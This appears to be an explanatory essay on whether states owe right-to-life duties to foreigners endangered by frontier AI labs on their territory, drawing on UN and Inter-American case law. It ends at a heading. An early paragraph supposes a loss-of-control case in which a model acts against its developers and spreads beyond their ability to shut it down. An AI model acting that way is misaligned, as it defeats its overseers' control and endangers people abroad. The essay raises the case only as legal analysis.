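# Extraterritorial Human Rights Duties and the Right to Life as Grounds Against Foreign AI Risk

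## What does it mean for a state to owe human rights duties to people abroad?

Human rights treaties are agreements between states about how each will treat people, usually those on its own territory. A government that tortures its population, or fails to protect it from violent gangs, can be held responsible under the treaties it has joined. An extraterritorial human rights duty is one that a state owes to people outside its territory. Lawyers first argued about such duties mainly in cases of war, occupation and border control. The debate has since widened, and *The Routledge Handbook on Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, edited by Gibney, Erdem Türkelli and colleagues, has chapters on sanctions, sovereign debt, arms exports, surveillance and cross-border pollution. A newer question is whether such duties apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at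 a given time, including unreleased ones, and the work of developing them.

Suppose a private laboratory in state H is testing a powerful, unreleased AI model. H's government knows roughly what the laboratory does and has the power to inspect it or stop it. If the test goes wrong, people in another state, M, could die. They have no vote in H, no court there will hear them, and their own government has no authority over the laboratory. H is the host state, where the developer works, and M is an exposed state, whose population the work could harm.

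The deaths could result from misuse, an accident or loss of control. In misuse, someone uses the model, or a stolen copy of it, for example to design a pathogen or attack a hospital network. In an accident, the laboratory makes a mistake, such as connecting an autonomous system to real infrastructure when it meant to use a simulation. In loss of control, the model acts against its developers' intentions and spreads to computers where they cannot shut it down. All three could happen even if the laboratory has no office, customer or server in M. The differences still matter legally, because an accident is much like a chemical leak, misuse involves a criminal's own decision between the laboratory's conduct and the deaths, and loss of control has no close legal precedent.

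A human rights lawyer would ask two questions to decide whether H has wronged the people of M by letting the test go ahead. The first is whether H owes these people anything at all, which is a question of jurisdiction. In human rights treaties, jurisdiction means the relationship that must exist between a state and a person before the state owes that person the treaty's rights, whereas in everyday legal usage it means a court's power to hear a case or a state's power to make law. The second question is whether H has taken enough care, which lawyers call due diligence. This is a standard of conduct, so a state does not breach it merely by failing to prevent a harm.

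The first question is whether the people affected are within the state's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* (2017) calls jurisdiction a "necessary precondition" of a state's responsibility, and Besson, in *The Extraterritoriality of the ECHR*, calls it the trigger of human rights duties. If M's people are outside H's jurisdiction, H does not breach the treaty, however careless it has been. Even if they are within it, H may have a complete defence, because it may have supervised the laboratory properly and the harm happened anyway.

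M's government would also have a complaint of its own. Under the no-harm rule of customary international law, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. The classic case is the arbitration between the United States and Canada, decided in 1938 and 1941, over fumes that drifted across the border from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia. A state owes this duty to M's government, which may trade the claim away or never raise it, whereas it owes a human rights duty to the people themselves. It also owes the human rights duty to governments other than M's, since every party to the treaty has a legal interest in every other party's performance, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004).

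### The wording of the treaties

Three treaties matter most here. The one open to states worldwide is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or the Covenant. Under Article 2(1), each party undertakes to respect and to ensure the Covenant's rights to all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Under Article 6, "every human being" has the right to life, the law must protect that right, and no state may take life arbitrarily.

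Whether the Covenant protects people in M depends largely on the meaning of "and" in Article 2(1). Read literally, the word sets two conditions, and someone at home in M does not meet the territorial one. The UN Human Rights Committee, the eighteen independent experts who monitor the Covenant, reads the phrase as covering two groups: everyone in the state's territory and everyone subject to its jurisdiction. On that reading, people in M need only be subject to the state's jurisdiction. Some governments reject this reading.

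The Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights* is easier to apply abroad. Article 4 protects life, and Article 1(1) requires the parties to ensure the convention's rights to "all persons subject to their jurisdiction", without mentioning territory. The 1968 draft, like the Covenant, covered only people who were both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The conference that adopted the final text removed the reference to territory, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights infers from this that the parties' duties extend beyond their borders.

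In Europe the governing text is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights. Its parties "shall secure to everyone within their jurisdiction" the rights it contains. Article 2, on the right to life, deals mostly with deliberate killing and the use of force, in contexts such as the death penalty, self-defence, arrests and riots, and does not mention hazardous industries. A claimant from M would have to rely on its opening sentence, under which everyone's right to life "shall be protected by law". The same words appear in Article 6 of the Covenant and Article 4 of the American Convention, and they are the natural textual basis for a duty to protect people from dangers the state did not create.

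None of the three treaties defines jurisdiction. Judges and experts have had to work out its meaning case by case, which is why the answer for H and M is open to argument.

### Respecting and ensuring

The Covenant requires states both to "respect" and to "ensure" rights, and the difference matters in the laboratory example. To respect the right to life, a state must not take life arbitrarily through its own soldiers, police or officials. To ensure it, the state must also protect people from others. If H's defence ministry ran the test itself, a claim on behalf of M's people could rely on the duty to respect. Because a private company runs it, the claim must rely on the duty to ensure.

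They cannot accuse the company of violating the Covenant, because only states are parties to it. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted in its 2004 comment that the Covenant's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", meaning that they do not bind private persons towards one another in international law. But the Committee added that a state has not fully done its duty until it protects people against private acts as well as against its own agents. A state may therefore violate the Covenant by permitting such acts, or by failing to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress the harm they cause. The wrong in the example is H's failure to supervise, which is separate from anything the laboratory does.

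The leading statement on the right to life is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. Under it, the duty to protect life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" from private persons and entities, but states need only take reasonable measures "that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them". The Committee's examples include continuous supervision of private transport companies, private hospitals and private security firms. Within H's own borders, an AI laboratory could easily be added to that list.

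Two other features of the comment would help the people of M. The Committee counts any foreseeable and preventable life-ending harm caused by an act or omission as a deprivation of life, so nobody has to show that H meant to hurt anyone. A state may also violate Article 6 by exposing people to a threat even if no one dies, so the people of M would not need to wait for a disaster before bringing a claim.

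Declaring an emergency would not release H from its duties either. All three treaties let states suspend some rights in a crisis, but none lets them suspend the right to life, except that the European Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The UN Human Rights Committee does think an emergency may affect how much a state must do to protect life. A host state that believed it was in a desperate technological race with a rival might try that argument.

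The duty to respect is easier to apply abroad than the duty to protect. H can refrain from killing foreigners without having any power over them. To protect them from somebody else, H needs power over something, and the dispute about jurisdiction is largely about what that something has to be.

### Three models of jurisdiction

The most settled view is that a state owes human rights duties to people abroad when it controls the territory they are in. Suppose H's army occupies a town in M. The town remains part of M, but H now controls it, so the townspeople fall under H's jurisdiction. H must then keep its soldiers from shooting them and also protect them from murderers and unsafe factories, much as it protects its own citizens. Milanovic (2011), in *Extraterritorial application of human rights treaties*, calls this the spatial model.

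A state can also have jurisdiction through its control over a person, which Milanovic calls the personal model. Suppose H's agents hold a citizen of M in a cell in a third country. H controls no territory there beyond the cell, but it decides whether the prisoner eats or lives. The UN Human Rights Committee considers detention enough to bring someone within a state's effective control, wherever they are held. The idea goes back at least to 1981, when the Committee found against Uruguay in the case of Lilian Celiberti de Casariego, whom Uruguayan agents had seized in Brazil. On this ground, H owes duties to the prisoner but not to people living near the prison.

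Neither model helps the people threatened by the laboratory. H has no troops in M and holds none of its citizens.

The remaining basis for jurisdiction is control over the source of the harm. Suppose a private company in H operates a dam just upstream of the border, the dam is cracking, and a village in M lies in the valley below. H controls neither the valley nor the villagers, but it controls the dam in the sense that it can send inspectors, order repairs or have the reservoir drained. It can also foresee what will happen if it does none of this. On the causal model of jurisdiction, people abroad come under a state's jurisdiction when it controls the source of a foreseeable harm to their rights, so the villagers come under H's. The UN Human Rights Committee adopted a form of this model in 2018 for activities whose effect on life abroad is "direct and reasonably foreseeable", and the Inter-American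 Court had done so for environmental damage a year earlier. The European Court of Human Rights has not gone as far.

Once a laboratory replaces the dam, the human rights argument against foreign AI risk is more or less complete. Its main attraction is that it places the duty on the state with the power to act. H is the only state that can inspect the laboratory, so if H owes nothing to the people of M, then no government able to reduce the danger owes them anything under human rights law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has warned that human rights duties do not authorise states to breach the principle of non-intervention, but H would not breach it by inspecting a laboratory in its own territory under its own laws.

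The main objection to the causal model is its breadth. Many domestic government decisions, such as setting interest rates, restricting exports of medicine and licensing coal plants, have foreseeable effects on lives abroad. If every such effect created jurisdiction, each state would owe duties to most of the world's population, and the concept of jurisdiction would no longer limit anything. The Inter-American Court has described jurisdiction beyond a state's borders as exceptional, to be interpreted restrictively. Defenders of the model reply that the harm must be direct as well as foreseeable, and that due diligence requires only reasonable care. This reply is persuasive for a dam, because the water's path is predictable. It is less clear how well the directness requirement would limit jurisdiction when the danger is software that somebody can copy in one country, alter in another and use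 in a third.

### How much weight each kind of text carries

The two authorities that most favour M's people are a general comment and an advisory opinion. H's lawyers would begin by pointing out that neither is a judgment.

A court's judgment formally binds only the parties to the case. States that are parties to the European Convention promise to follow the European Court's final judgment in any case they are party to, and a committee of member governments supervises their compliance. Parties to the American Convention make a similar promise, and a claimant can enforce an award of compensation through the losing state's own courts. But the Inter-American Court can decide a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction over disputes.

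An advisory opinion answers a legal question without a dispute, so there is no defendant for the court to order to do anything. Any member of the Organization of American States may put a question to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and Colombia's 2016 request led to the court's 2017 opinion. Under the American Convention, states promise to comply with the court's judgments but not its advisory opinions. The court nonetheless calls its opinions a "mandatory reference" for national authorities checking whether domestic law is compatible with the Convention. It also regards them as legally relevant for members of the organisation that never joined the Convention. The European Court of Human Rights has a much weaker advisory power. It may give opinions to the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, but not on the content or scope of the rights themselves. Under a separate optional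 protocol, the highest national courts may ask it about the rights, but only within a case already before them.

A general comment is a treaty body's published interpretation of its treaty. FIDH's *General comments*, a guide from an international federation of human rights groups, describes these texts as the main way treaty bodies publish their interpretations, and as very useful to people who bring individual complaints. General comments are authoritative because of who writes them and how often lawyers rely on them, but they are not binding in themselves. The eighteen members of the Human Rights Committee sit in a personal capacity, and governments neither negotiate the comments nor vote on them. The Covenant binds H, and the comment is a weighty opinion about what the Covenant means. H can tell the Committee that it reads Article 2(1) differently, and the Committee cannot compel it to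 change its reading.

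## What does the UN Human Rights Committee say about threats to life outside a state's territory?

The Committee set out its position in General Comment 36, adopted in 2018 to replace two comments on the right to life from the 1980s. Paragraphs 22 and 63 are the main ones on activities that endanger people abroad. The people of M would need both, along with some more general paragraphs on which dangers count and how much a state must do about them.

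In Goodman, Heyns and Shany's *Human Rights, Deprivation of Life and National Security*, an interview about the comment, Committee members Shany and Christof Heyns explain that the Committee used "must" or "shall" for standards it considered binding and "should" for those it did not.

### Which threats count

Under paragraph 7, a state can violate the right to life even if everyone survives. The UN Human Rights Committee cites its own decision in Chongwe v. Zambia, in which police shot and wounded an opposition politician. The principle also covers a laboratory whose test might go wrong, but the precedent is quite different because the state's own officers had already fired.

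The Committee took the limit on disproportionate burdens in paragraph 21 from a 2006 judgment of the Inter-American Court on an indigenous community in Paraguay. The same paragraph requires states to act on "reasonably foreseen" threats of murder by criminals and armed groups. This phrase is narrower and could matter in a misuse case, because it suggests threats that the authorities actually saw coming. If a terrorist group used a model from H's laboratory to attack M, H could argue that it only had to act on a plot it knew about. M's lawyers would answer that a laboratory with poor security is itself a foreseeable threat from a private entity. The difference between "foreseen" and "foreseeable" may also just be loose drafting.

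M itself must protect its people from foreign corporations that operate on its territory, and it should plan for disasters, among which the Committee lists radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks on essential services. These duties would be useful if the developer sold its model in M, but they give M's government no power over a laboratory in H.

### From power over a person to power over a person's life

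In its 2004 comment, the Committee applied the Covenant to anyone "within the power or effective control" of a state, wherever that person was. Under paragraph 63 of General Comment 36, a state now owes duties to everyone over whose "enjoyment of the right to life" it has power or effective control. The new reading "clarifies and arguably expands" the old one, according to Northeastern University's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life*.

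If H's pilot fires a missile from a drone at a man in M, H does not hold the man or control his village, so under the older wording its lawyers could deny that he was within its power. Under the new wording he is within its power, because H decides whether he lives. The Committee adds that a state's jurisdiction includes people outside any territory it controls if its "military or other activities" affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". For this it cites only its 2014 review of the United States. Heyns and Shany confirm in Goodman and colleagues that the Committee used this approach in that review to examine drone killings, and that it has also used it to examine American and British surveillance programmes.

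The Committee defines neither "direct" nor "reasonably foreseeable". Foreseeability presumably depends on what the state knew or should have known at the time. In its decisions on deportation, the Committee asks whether a violation abroad was a necessary and foreseeable consequence of sending the person there, based on what the state knew when it acted. Directness concerns how the activity leads to the death. It presumably excludes deaths that follow from a rise in interest rates, because these would come about through the decisions of many other people.

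### Why paragraph 22 suits a private laboratory better

The sentence about people abroad in paragraph 63 concerns the state's own activities, so it covers a private laboratory's commercial test only if H's government commissions or runs the test. Paragraph 22 expressly includes the activities of companies based in a state's territory. It requires states to use legislation and other means to keep "all activities taking place in whole or in part within their territory" consistent with Article 6, if those activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people outside that territory.

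The laboratory example fits this description well, because a company carries out the test in H and H can legislate for it. Whether the harm is direct and foreseeable would still be open to argument. The words "in whole or in part" also cover a developer that trains a model in one country and tests it in another, so each of those countries would have a duty.

H's best reply is that paragraph 22 describes what a state must do but doesn't settle whether the people affected are under its jurisdiction. Paragraph 63 defines jurisdiction, and its sentence about people abroad ends with a cross-reference to paragraph 22 in brackets. M would have to argue that this reference brings people endangered by private activities within H's jurisdiction. That is the natural reading, since the reference would otherwise have little purpose, but a bracketed cross-reference is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

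### The environment and weapons

In paragraph 62 the Committee names environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development among the most serious threats to the lives of present and future generations. It wants states to read their duties under environmental law and Article 6 in light of each other. They should therefore carry out environmental impact assessments, consult other states about activities likely to have a significant impact on the environment, notify them of emergencies and give due regard to the precautionary approach.

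The wording does not extend the same protections to AI, though M would want a risk assessment before the test, consultation, and a warning if something went wrong. This part uses "should" throughout, and the consultation duty concerns environmental impact. M could ask the Committee to reason by analogy, but the Committee was drawing on decades of environmental treaties and declarations, and there is much less law on AI.

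The passage on weapons is more directly relevant to AI. Under paragraph 65, states that study or develop weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". The Committee gives the example of autonomous weapon systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which it thinks should not be developed and put into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Many advocates of AI regulation want the same for frontier models, but a general-purpose model is not a weapon, at least until an army adapts it as one.

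Paragraph 66 may be more useful in a misuse case. It requires states to do everything necessary to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to non-state actors. If a model could guide a terrorist group through making a pathogen, M could argue that H's duty to prevent proliferation extends to the model. H would point out that the paragraph refers states back to their existing international obligations, such as the convention on biological weapons, and that these were not written with software in mind.

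### How the text changed, and who objected

The Human Rights Committee adopted a first draft of its *General comment No. 36 on article 6 of the International Covenant* in July 2017 and invited comments on it. In that draft, the duty in paragraph 7 covered "all threats that can result in loss of life", while the final text covers only reasonably foreseeable ones. The final text also adds a duty for states to take adequate measures against the accidental use of weapons of mass destruction.

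NGOs mostly wanted the Committee to go further. In *The Right to Life* (2017), Amnesty International asked it to recognise life-threatening situations as a category separate from threats, and the final paragraph 7 includes them. Amnesty also asked the Committee to drop the requirement that a death be "foreseeable and preventable" from the definition of deprivation of life, or to keep only "foreseeable", but both words remain. The International Commission of Jurists (2015), an association of judges and lawyers, had asked for a clear duty to protect life against business enterprises, and several paragraphs now include one.

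Governments could also comment, but their most relevant objections came in other proceedings. The United States reads Article 2(1) as covering only people on its own territory. Israel maintained in its 2014 review that the Covenant is territorially bound and does not apply in the Occupied Territories, a position the Human Rights Committee regretted. Canada's objection was narrower, and more relevant to AI, because it concerned private companies.

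### Canadian companies in the West Bank

Canada made its argument in Yassin v. Canada, which the Committee decided in July 2017, at the session where it adopted the draft. The complainants were Palestinians from the West Bank village of Bil'in. Two companies registered in Quebec, Green Park International and Green Mount International, had helped to build an Israeli settlement neighbourhood on about a quarter of the village's historical land, where families had grown olives and grazed sheep and goats. The villagers sued the companies in Quebec in 2008, but the courts there declined the case because they thought Israeli courts were better placed to hear it. The villagers then complained to the Committee that Canada had failed to regulate the companies and had left them without a remedy. They relied on their rights to free movement, to their homes and to their culture, and on the ban on ill-treatment,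 but not on the right to life.

Canada replied that it had no jurisdiction of any kind over people in Bil'in. It said that no Canadian official had taken part in the events there, and that its only connection with those events was the companies' registration. It also quoted the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to their official commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. This argument would help H less than it helped Canada, because the laboratory does its work in H.

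In its *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017), the Human Rights Committee accepted the principle behind the complaint but ruled the complaint inadmissible. It held that in some situations a state must ensure that companies under its jurisdiction do not impair Covenant rights abroad, particularly when the alleged violations are as serious as those in this case. But the villagers who brought the complaint had not provided enough information to judge whether Canada had failed to exercise due diligence. The Committee wanted to know what regulations governed the companies, whether Canada could effectively have regulated this work, what exactly the companies had done, and what Canada could reasonably have known about it, including its foreseeable consequences. A claimant from M would need the same information about the laboratory, and much of it would be secret.

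Two members, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, agreed with the outcome but found the reasoning incomplete. They observed that a duty to supervise companies does not by itself put the people harmed by those companies under the state's jurisdiction. H's lawyers could exploit the same gap between paragraphs 22 and 63. To close it, the two members suggested that a state would have jurisdiction if it could effectively regulate the company and actually knew of its activities and their necessary and foreseeable consequences for human rights. H can certainly regulate a laboratory on its own soil. Whether it knows enough depends on what its officials have found out about unreleased models, so a government might avoid jurisdiction by taking care not to ask, which looks like a defect in the test.

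The Committee never decided whether Canada had broken the Covenant, but a year later it cited the case in support of paragraph 22. In February 2026 MiningWatch, a Canadian coalition, raised the conduct of Canadian mining companies abroad in a submission for the Committee's latest review of Canada.

### A shipwreck outside Italian waters

The Committee did find a violation in A.S. and others v. Italy. On 11 October 2013 a fishing boat that had left Libya with more than 400 people on board, mostly Syrian refugees, began to take on water after an armed boat had fired on it. A passenger rang the Italian emergency number and gave the boat's position, 113 kilometres south of the Italian island of Lampedusa. Malta coordinates rescues in that part of the sea, so the rescue centre in Rome passed the case to Malta, which accepted it in writing at 2.35 p.m. An Italian navy ship, the Libra, was about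 an hour away. According to intercepted phone calls, the navy ordered the ship to move farther away so that the Maltese would not spot it and leave the rescue to Italy. Rome confirmed that the Libra was on its way only at 5.07 p.m., after the boat had capsized. An estimated 200 or more people died.

Relatives of thirteen passengers complained against both countries. In the Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021), the majority concluded that the passengers had been under Italy's jurisdiction because of a "special relationship of dependency". The relationship was partly factual, because the passengers had contacted Rome first, the Libra was close by and the Rome centre had stayed involved. It was also partly legal, because the law of the sea obliged Italy to respond reasonably to distress calls and to cooperate in other states' rescues. The majority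 therefore found that Italy's decisions had affected the passengers directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way, much as paragraph 63 requires.

The majority then applied the due diligence standard of paragraph 21, including its limit on disproportionate burdens, to people on the high seas. Italy lost because it could not explain the delays or refute the evidence about the order to the Libra, and it had also taken too long to investigate. The majority considered the passengers to be under Maltese jurisdiction as well, but the complaint against Malta was inadmissible under the rule that complainants must first use the national courts. Border Violence Monitoring Network's *Case of A.S. et al* lists this rule among the provisions at issue.

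Five of the fifteen members dissented in the Italian case, among them Shany and Heyns, who had publicly defended the new wording of paragraph 63. Together with Photini Pazartzis, they argued that the majority had confused a state's potential to bring people under its control with actually doing so, and that only actual control creates jurisdiction. Italy could have taken charge of the passengers earlier but did so only at 6.30 p.m., when the Libra began to coordinate the rescue on the spot. The three also feared that overlapping jurisdiction would disrupt the system of rescue zones, which is meant to make one state responsible for each area. David Moore relied on the same zones to argue that Italy's jurisdiction at sea should extend no further than its own zone. Andreas Zimmermann warned that states might keep their ships away from boats in distress to avoid creating a relationship of dependency.

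Hélène Tigroudja voted with the majority but thought its reasoning confused what Italy was obliged to do with whether it had jurisdiction. She would have preferred the causal test from the deportation cases. *Rescue at Sea and the Establishment of Jurisdiction* (Opinio Juris, 2021) includes the criticism that a rescue zone is not a zone of jurisdiction. It also defends the outcome, arguing that a state has effective control over people in a boat who depend on that state, once it knows of their situation.

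### Does the duty extend to a whole population?

Neither decision establishes a duty towards a whole foreign population. The people on the boat were a limited group who were in touch with the Italian authorities by phone and had only hours to live. The majority also tied its finding to "the particular circumstances of the case". The people of M have made no distress call to H, and no treaty comparable to the law of the sea sets out H's duties towards them. In Yassin the complainants were villagers who had already lost their land.

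M's position is stronger than the passengers' in an important respect, because H allows the dangerous work on its own territory and can stop it, whereas Italy failed to help but did not cause the shipwreck. The dissenters' objection to holding a state answerable for people it merely could have rescued has less force against a state that hosts the source of the danger. But they also required actual control over the individuals themselves, which H does not have over anyone in M. Their opinion does not discuss paragraph 63, so it is unclear how they would reconcile this requirement with it.

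The size of the group should not matter in principle, because paragraph 22 does not require potential victims to be identified in advance. A state that supervises its railways, for example, protects whoever boards a train. But members of a large group may be unable to complain to the Committee. Only individuals can complain, which is why the Committee refused to hear Bil'in's village council in Yassin, and they must also be victims. The 2017 draft would have required them to show that the state had directly violated their rights or that they faced a "real and personalized risk". The Committee left this passage out of the final comment, but the Optional Protocol, the separate treaty that allows individual complaints, still accepts them only from victims, and that requirement has defeated complaints about nuclear weapons. A resident of M who faces the same small risk as everyone else there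 could fail for the same reason, so H might owe a duty to millions of people who could not enforce it before the Committee.

### Has the Committee exceeded the treaty?

Critics argue that the Committee has rewritten Article 2(1). In his dissent, Moore saw strong arguments for reading the article's "and" literally, which would exclude almost everyone abroad. The support for the new wording is also thin, because the Committee cites only its own work. For paragraph 63 it cites its 2004 comment and its reviews of Britain and the United States, and for the reference to companies in paragraph 22 it cites Yassin and its reviews of Canada, Germany and South Korea. Canada had already argued in Yassin that such reviews encourage states to regulate their companies abroad but do not oblige them to. A government that takes this view has little reason to accept a comment that relies on those reviews.

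Heyns and Shany reply, in Goodman and colleagues, that the new wording is consistent with the 2004 comment, in which jurisdiction already meant the application of governmental power. They think the new wording avoids gaps in protection without imposing "unreasonable and unforeseen obligations" on states. They add that the Committee did not reject the European Court's approach, since control over territory and control over persons still count. They answer the related charge that the Committee had turned non-binding standards into law by arguing that a comment meant to last for decades cannot include only rules that nobody disputes.

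The Committee has outside support for rejecting the literal reading of Article 2(1). A State Department memorandum (2014) acknowledged that the International Court of Justice, in two opinions, and several of America's closest allies had called that reading into question. The two opinions concerned military occupation, where a state controls the territory in which the victims live. They help show that the Covenant can apply abroad, but they give much less support to the claim that a state has jurisdiction over anyone whose life a private company on its soil endangers. In the Committee's own work, that claim rests on paragraph 22, the bracketed reference to that paragraph in paragraph 63, and a passage in Yassin, a complaint the Committee declined to decide.

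## What did the Inter-American Court decide in 2017, and who has followed it?

The UN Human Rights Committee gave few reasons for its view that people abroad are under a state's jurisdiction when that state's companies endanger them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had argued this more fully a year earlier, in an opinion that Colombia requested in March 2016.

Colombia was worried about large construction projects around the Caribbean, including shipping canals. It told the court that the work could fill the water with sediment, that heavier ship traffic could pollute it, and that coastal and island communities could lose their income from fishing and tourism. Some of those communities are Colombian and live on the islands of San Andrés, Providencia and Santa Catalina, which are much closer to Nicaragua than to the Colombian mainland. Nicaragua had plans at the time for a canal between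 the Caribbean and the Pacific. Colombia's request did not name Nicaragua, but at the hearing in March 2017 Guatemala's delegation asked the judges to consider Nicaragua's possible involvement, and mentioned that Colombia and Nicaragua were already opponents in a case before the International Court of Justice.

Colombia first asked whether an islander could be under the jurisdiction of another state that damaged the surrounding sea. It proposed a narrow test with four conditions. The islander would have to be in an area protected by an environmental treaty. The treaty would have to oblige its parties to prevent pollution there, and it would have to create "functional jurisdiction" in the area, the law of the sea's term for a coastal state's limited authority over particular activities, such as fishing, in its maritime zones. Finally, damage or a risk of damage attributable to the other state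 would have to violate or threaten the islander's rights. Colombia had in mind the Cartagena Convention, a treaty on the Caribbean marine environment in force since 1986.

The judges rejected this test. They reasoned that jurisdiction under the American Convention depends on a state's authority or control over a person, and that the person's presence in a treaty zone does not establish either. The parties to the Cartagena Convention had drawn its zone to divide up duties to control pollution, and had expressly left their claims to maritime jurisdiction unchanged. But the judges then considered cross-border damage in general, and their answer to that question does not depend on a treaty zone.

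### From control of the activity to jurisdiction over the victim

The court reasons in six main steps, in paragraphs 72 to 104 of the opinion. The "state of origin" is the state where the harmful activity takes place.

1. Jurisdiction is wider than territory. A state owes the convention's rights to everyone in its territory and to anyone else who is in any way subject to its authority, responsibility or control.
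2. Jurisdiction over people abroad is exceptional, and courts must justify it on the facts of each case. Most of the recognised examples involve soldiers or security forces, which was not the situation Colombia had described.
3. Parties to the convention must not stop one another from fulfilling it. Activities in one state should not deprive another of the ability to secure the rights of its own people.
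4. The no-harm rule already covers significant environmental damage to other states.
5. The state of origin has effective control over the activity and is in a position to prevent the harm.
6. When cross-border damage violates people's rights, those people are therefore under the jurisdiction of the state of origin, provided that there is a causal link between what happened on its territory and the violation.

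The fifth step is the controversial one. The judges had previously asked whether a state controls a person, but here they ask whether it controls an activity. They include both tests in their conclusions and don't explain how control over a canal project amounts to control over an islander. The European Court of Human Rights has declined to adopt the activity test.

The fifth step relies on the main attraction of the causal model, that the duty falls on the state able to act, and the third step supports this idea. If Nicaragua ruined the fishing grounds, Colombia could not protect its islanders' livelihoods however hard it tried, and the government of M is in the same position when the danger comes from a laboratory in H. But the third step concerns what parties to the American Convention owe one another, so it helps M only if both M and H have joined. The court was less restrictive about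 the victims, whom it described as people outside the state's territory.

The judges also limited this kind of jurisdiction. It covers potential victims only "for the purposes of" the state of origin's possible responsibility for failing to prevent the damage. H would have to take care that the laboratory did not kill people in M, but it would not have to give them schools or fair trials. This partly answers the objection that the causal model would make every state responsible for everyone's rights. Just as many people are protected, but each can claim very little.

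The court went furthest when it stated that a state must provide prompt and effective redress for significant cross-border harm even if international law does not prohibit the activity that caused it. This is hard to reconcile with due diligence. A claimant from M could cite the passage if H's supervision turned out to be adequate, though H would reply that the court had confused compensation for accidents with responsibility for human rights violations.

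### What the court left open

The court required a causal link but did not define it. At one point it describes a link between the act that began in the state's territory and the violation abroad. Two paragraphs later it describes one between the damage and the act or omission "of the State of origin". The difference matters when a private company runs the activity. Under either version, the people of M would have to show that the laboratory's test caused the deaths. Under the second, which is stricter, they would also have to show that H's failure to supervise caused them, presumably by proving that a proper inspection would have prevented them. The court did not explain whether the activity must be the main cause or whether a contribution is enough. It also did not require the harm to be "direct", whereas the UN Human Rights Committee did in 2018.

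They were somewhat clearer about the amount of harm. The state of origin is responsible only if the damage is "significant". The court took its definition from the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect, for example on health, property or agriculture, that can be measured objectively. A claim about deaths would easily meet this threshold. The harder problem for M is that the threshold concerns the size of the harm and not its probability.

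The most important of these gaps for frontier AI is whether risk alone creates jurisdiction, because the people of M want protection before anything goes wrong. Colombia had asked about rights that were "violated or are threatened". In its formal answer, the court wrote that a person is under the state of origin's jurisdiction "when transboundary harm or damage occurs", which suggests that M must wait for harm. But elsewhere the court referred to "potential victims" and defined the state of origin to include a state where a harmful activity could originate. The wider reading, under which risk is enough, makes more sense, because a duty to prevent damage would be useless if the state owed it to nobody until the damage had happened. H could still rely on the formal answer.

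It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond the environment. The fourth step relies on pollution cases, the Stockholm and Rio declarations and the law of the sea. But the judges concluded in general terms that states must take all necessary measures to keep activities on their territory from affecting the rights of people inside or outside it. M would rely on that conclusion, and H would argue that the court wrote it in answer to a question about the sea.

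The court heard little opposition. It received dozens of written submissions, mostly from universities, NGOs and individual lawyers. Argentina, Bolivia, Honduras and Panama were the only states besides Colombia to send any, though Guatemala spoke at the hearing. Nicaragua, Canada and the United States, the states with the most to lose from the causal model, took no part.

### Sixteen children and five governments

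The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the experts who monitor the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child, soon had to apply the test to a real dispute. In September 2019 sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the Committee that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were violating their rights to life, health and culture by failing to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Wildfire smoke in California had put one of the American children in hospital with asthma. A girl in Lagos was catching malaria several times a year, and a boy in the Marshall Islands had caught dengue.

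In Sacchi v. Argentina, Argentina did not dispute that a state can owe duties to people abroad. It quoted the 2017 opinion in its defence, arguing that the children who brought the complaint had not shown the causal link the opinion requires. It said nobody had connected its conduct with extreme heat in France, a fire in Tunisia or rising seas in the Marshall Islands. The children replied that Argentina's emissions were one of several causes of climate change and that only Argentina could reduce those emissions.

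The Committee on the Rights of the Child sided with the children on jurisdiction in its *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021). It decided that earlier case law from the UN Human Rights Committee and the European Court dealt with very different facts, and adopted the Inter-American test instead. It also required, even at the jurisdiction stage, that the harm had been reasonably foreseeable to the state at the time. This was easy to show because Argentina had signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2016, and did not contest that it had known about the dangers for decades.

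The members found that Argentina had effective control over the emissions because it could regulate their sources and enforce the rules. Under this broad standard, any government with working laws has effective control over the companies on its soil, even if it doesn't own them or know much about them. If the same reasoning applied to AI, H could hardly deny that it controlled the laboratory.

The decision is much weaker on causation. The members asked whether there was a "sufficient causal link" between Argentina's conduct and the children's injuries, but they mostly considered whether the harm was significant and foreseeable. They relied on scientific evidence that Argentina's emissions worsen climate change and that climate change harms people inside and outside the country. They did not estimate Argentina's share or trace any child's illness to it. They held that no state was excused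 just because many had caused the problem together. So a contribution was enough, at least to establish jurisdiction.

The children still lost, because none of them had gone to an Argentine court first. They had argued that this would be pointless because of a rule called *arraigo*, which lets Argentine defendants block a lawsuit by someone who has neither a home nor property in the country. Fifteen of the sixteen children had neither. Argentina denied that the rule would have stopped them, and the children could not give an example of a court using it against a foreigner in a similar environmental case. The members held that doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it. They dismissed the other four complaints on the same ground.

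The jurisdiction finding therefore did not decide the outcome, since the complaint would have failed on the Argentine remedies either way. It still deserves more weight than a general comment, because the two sides argued the point on specific facts and the members formally rejected the government's objection. But they left Argentina's responsibility for a later stage that the case never reached, so they did not say how much a state must do for people abroad who are under its jurisdiction.

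### The 2025 climate opinion

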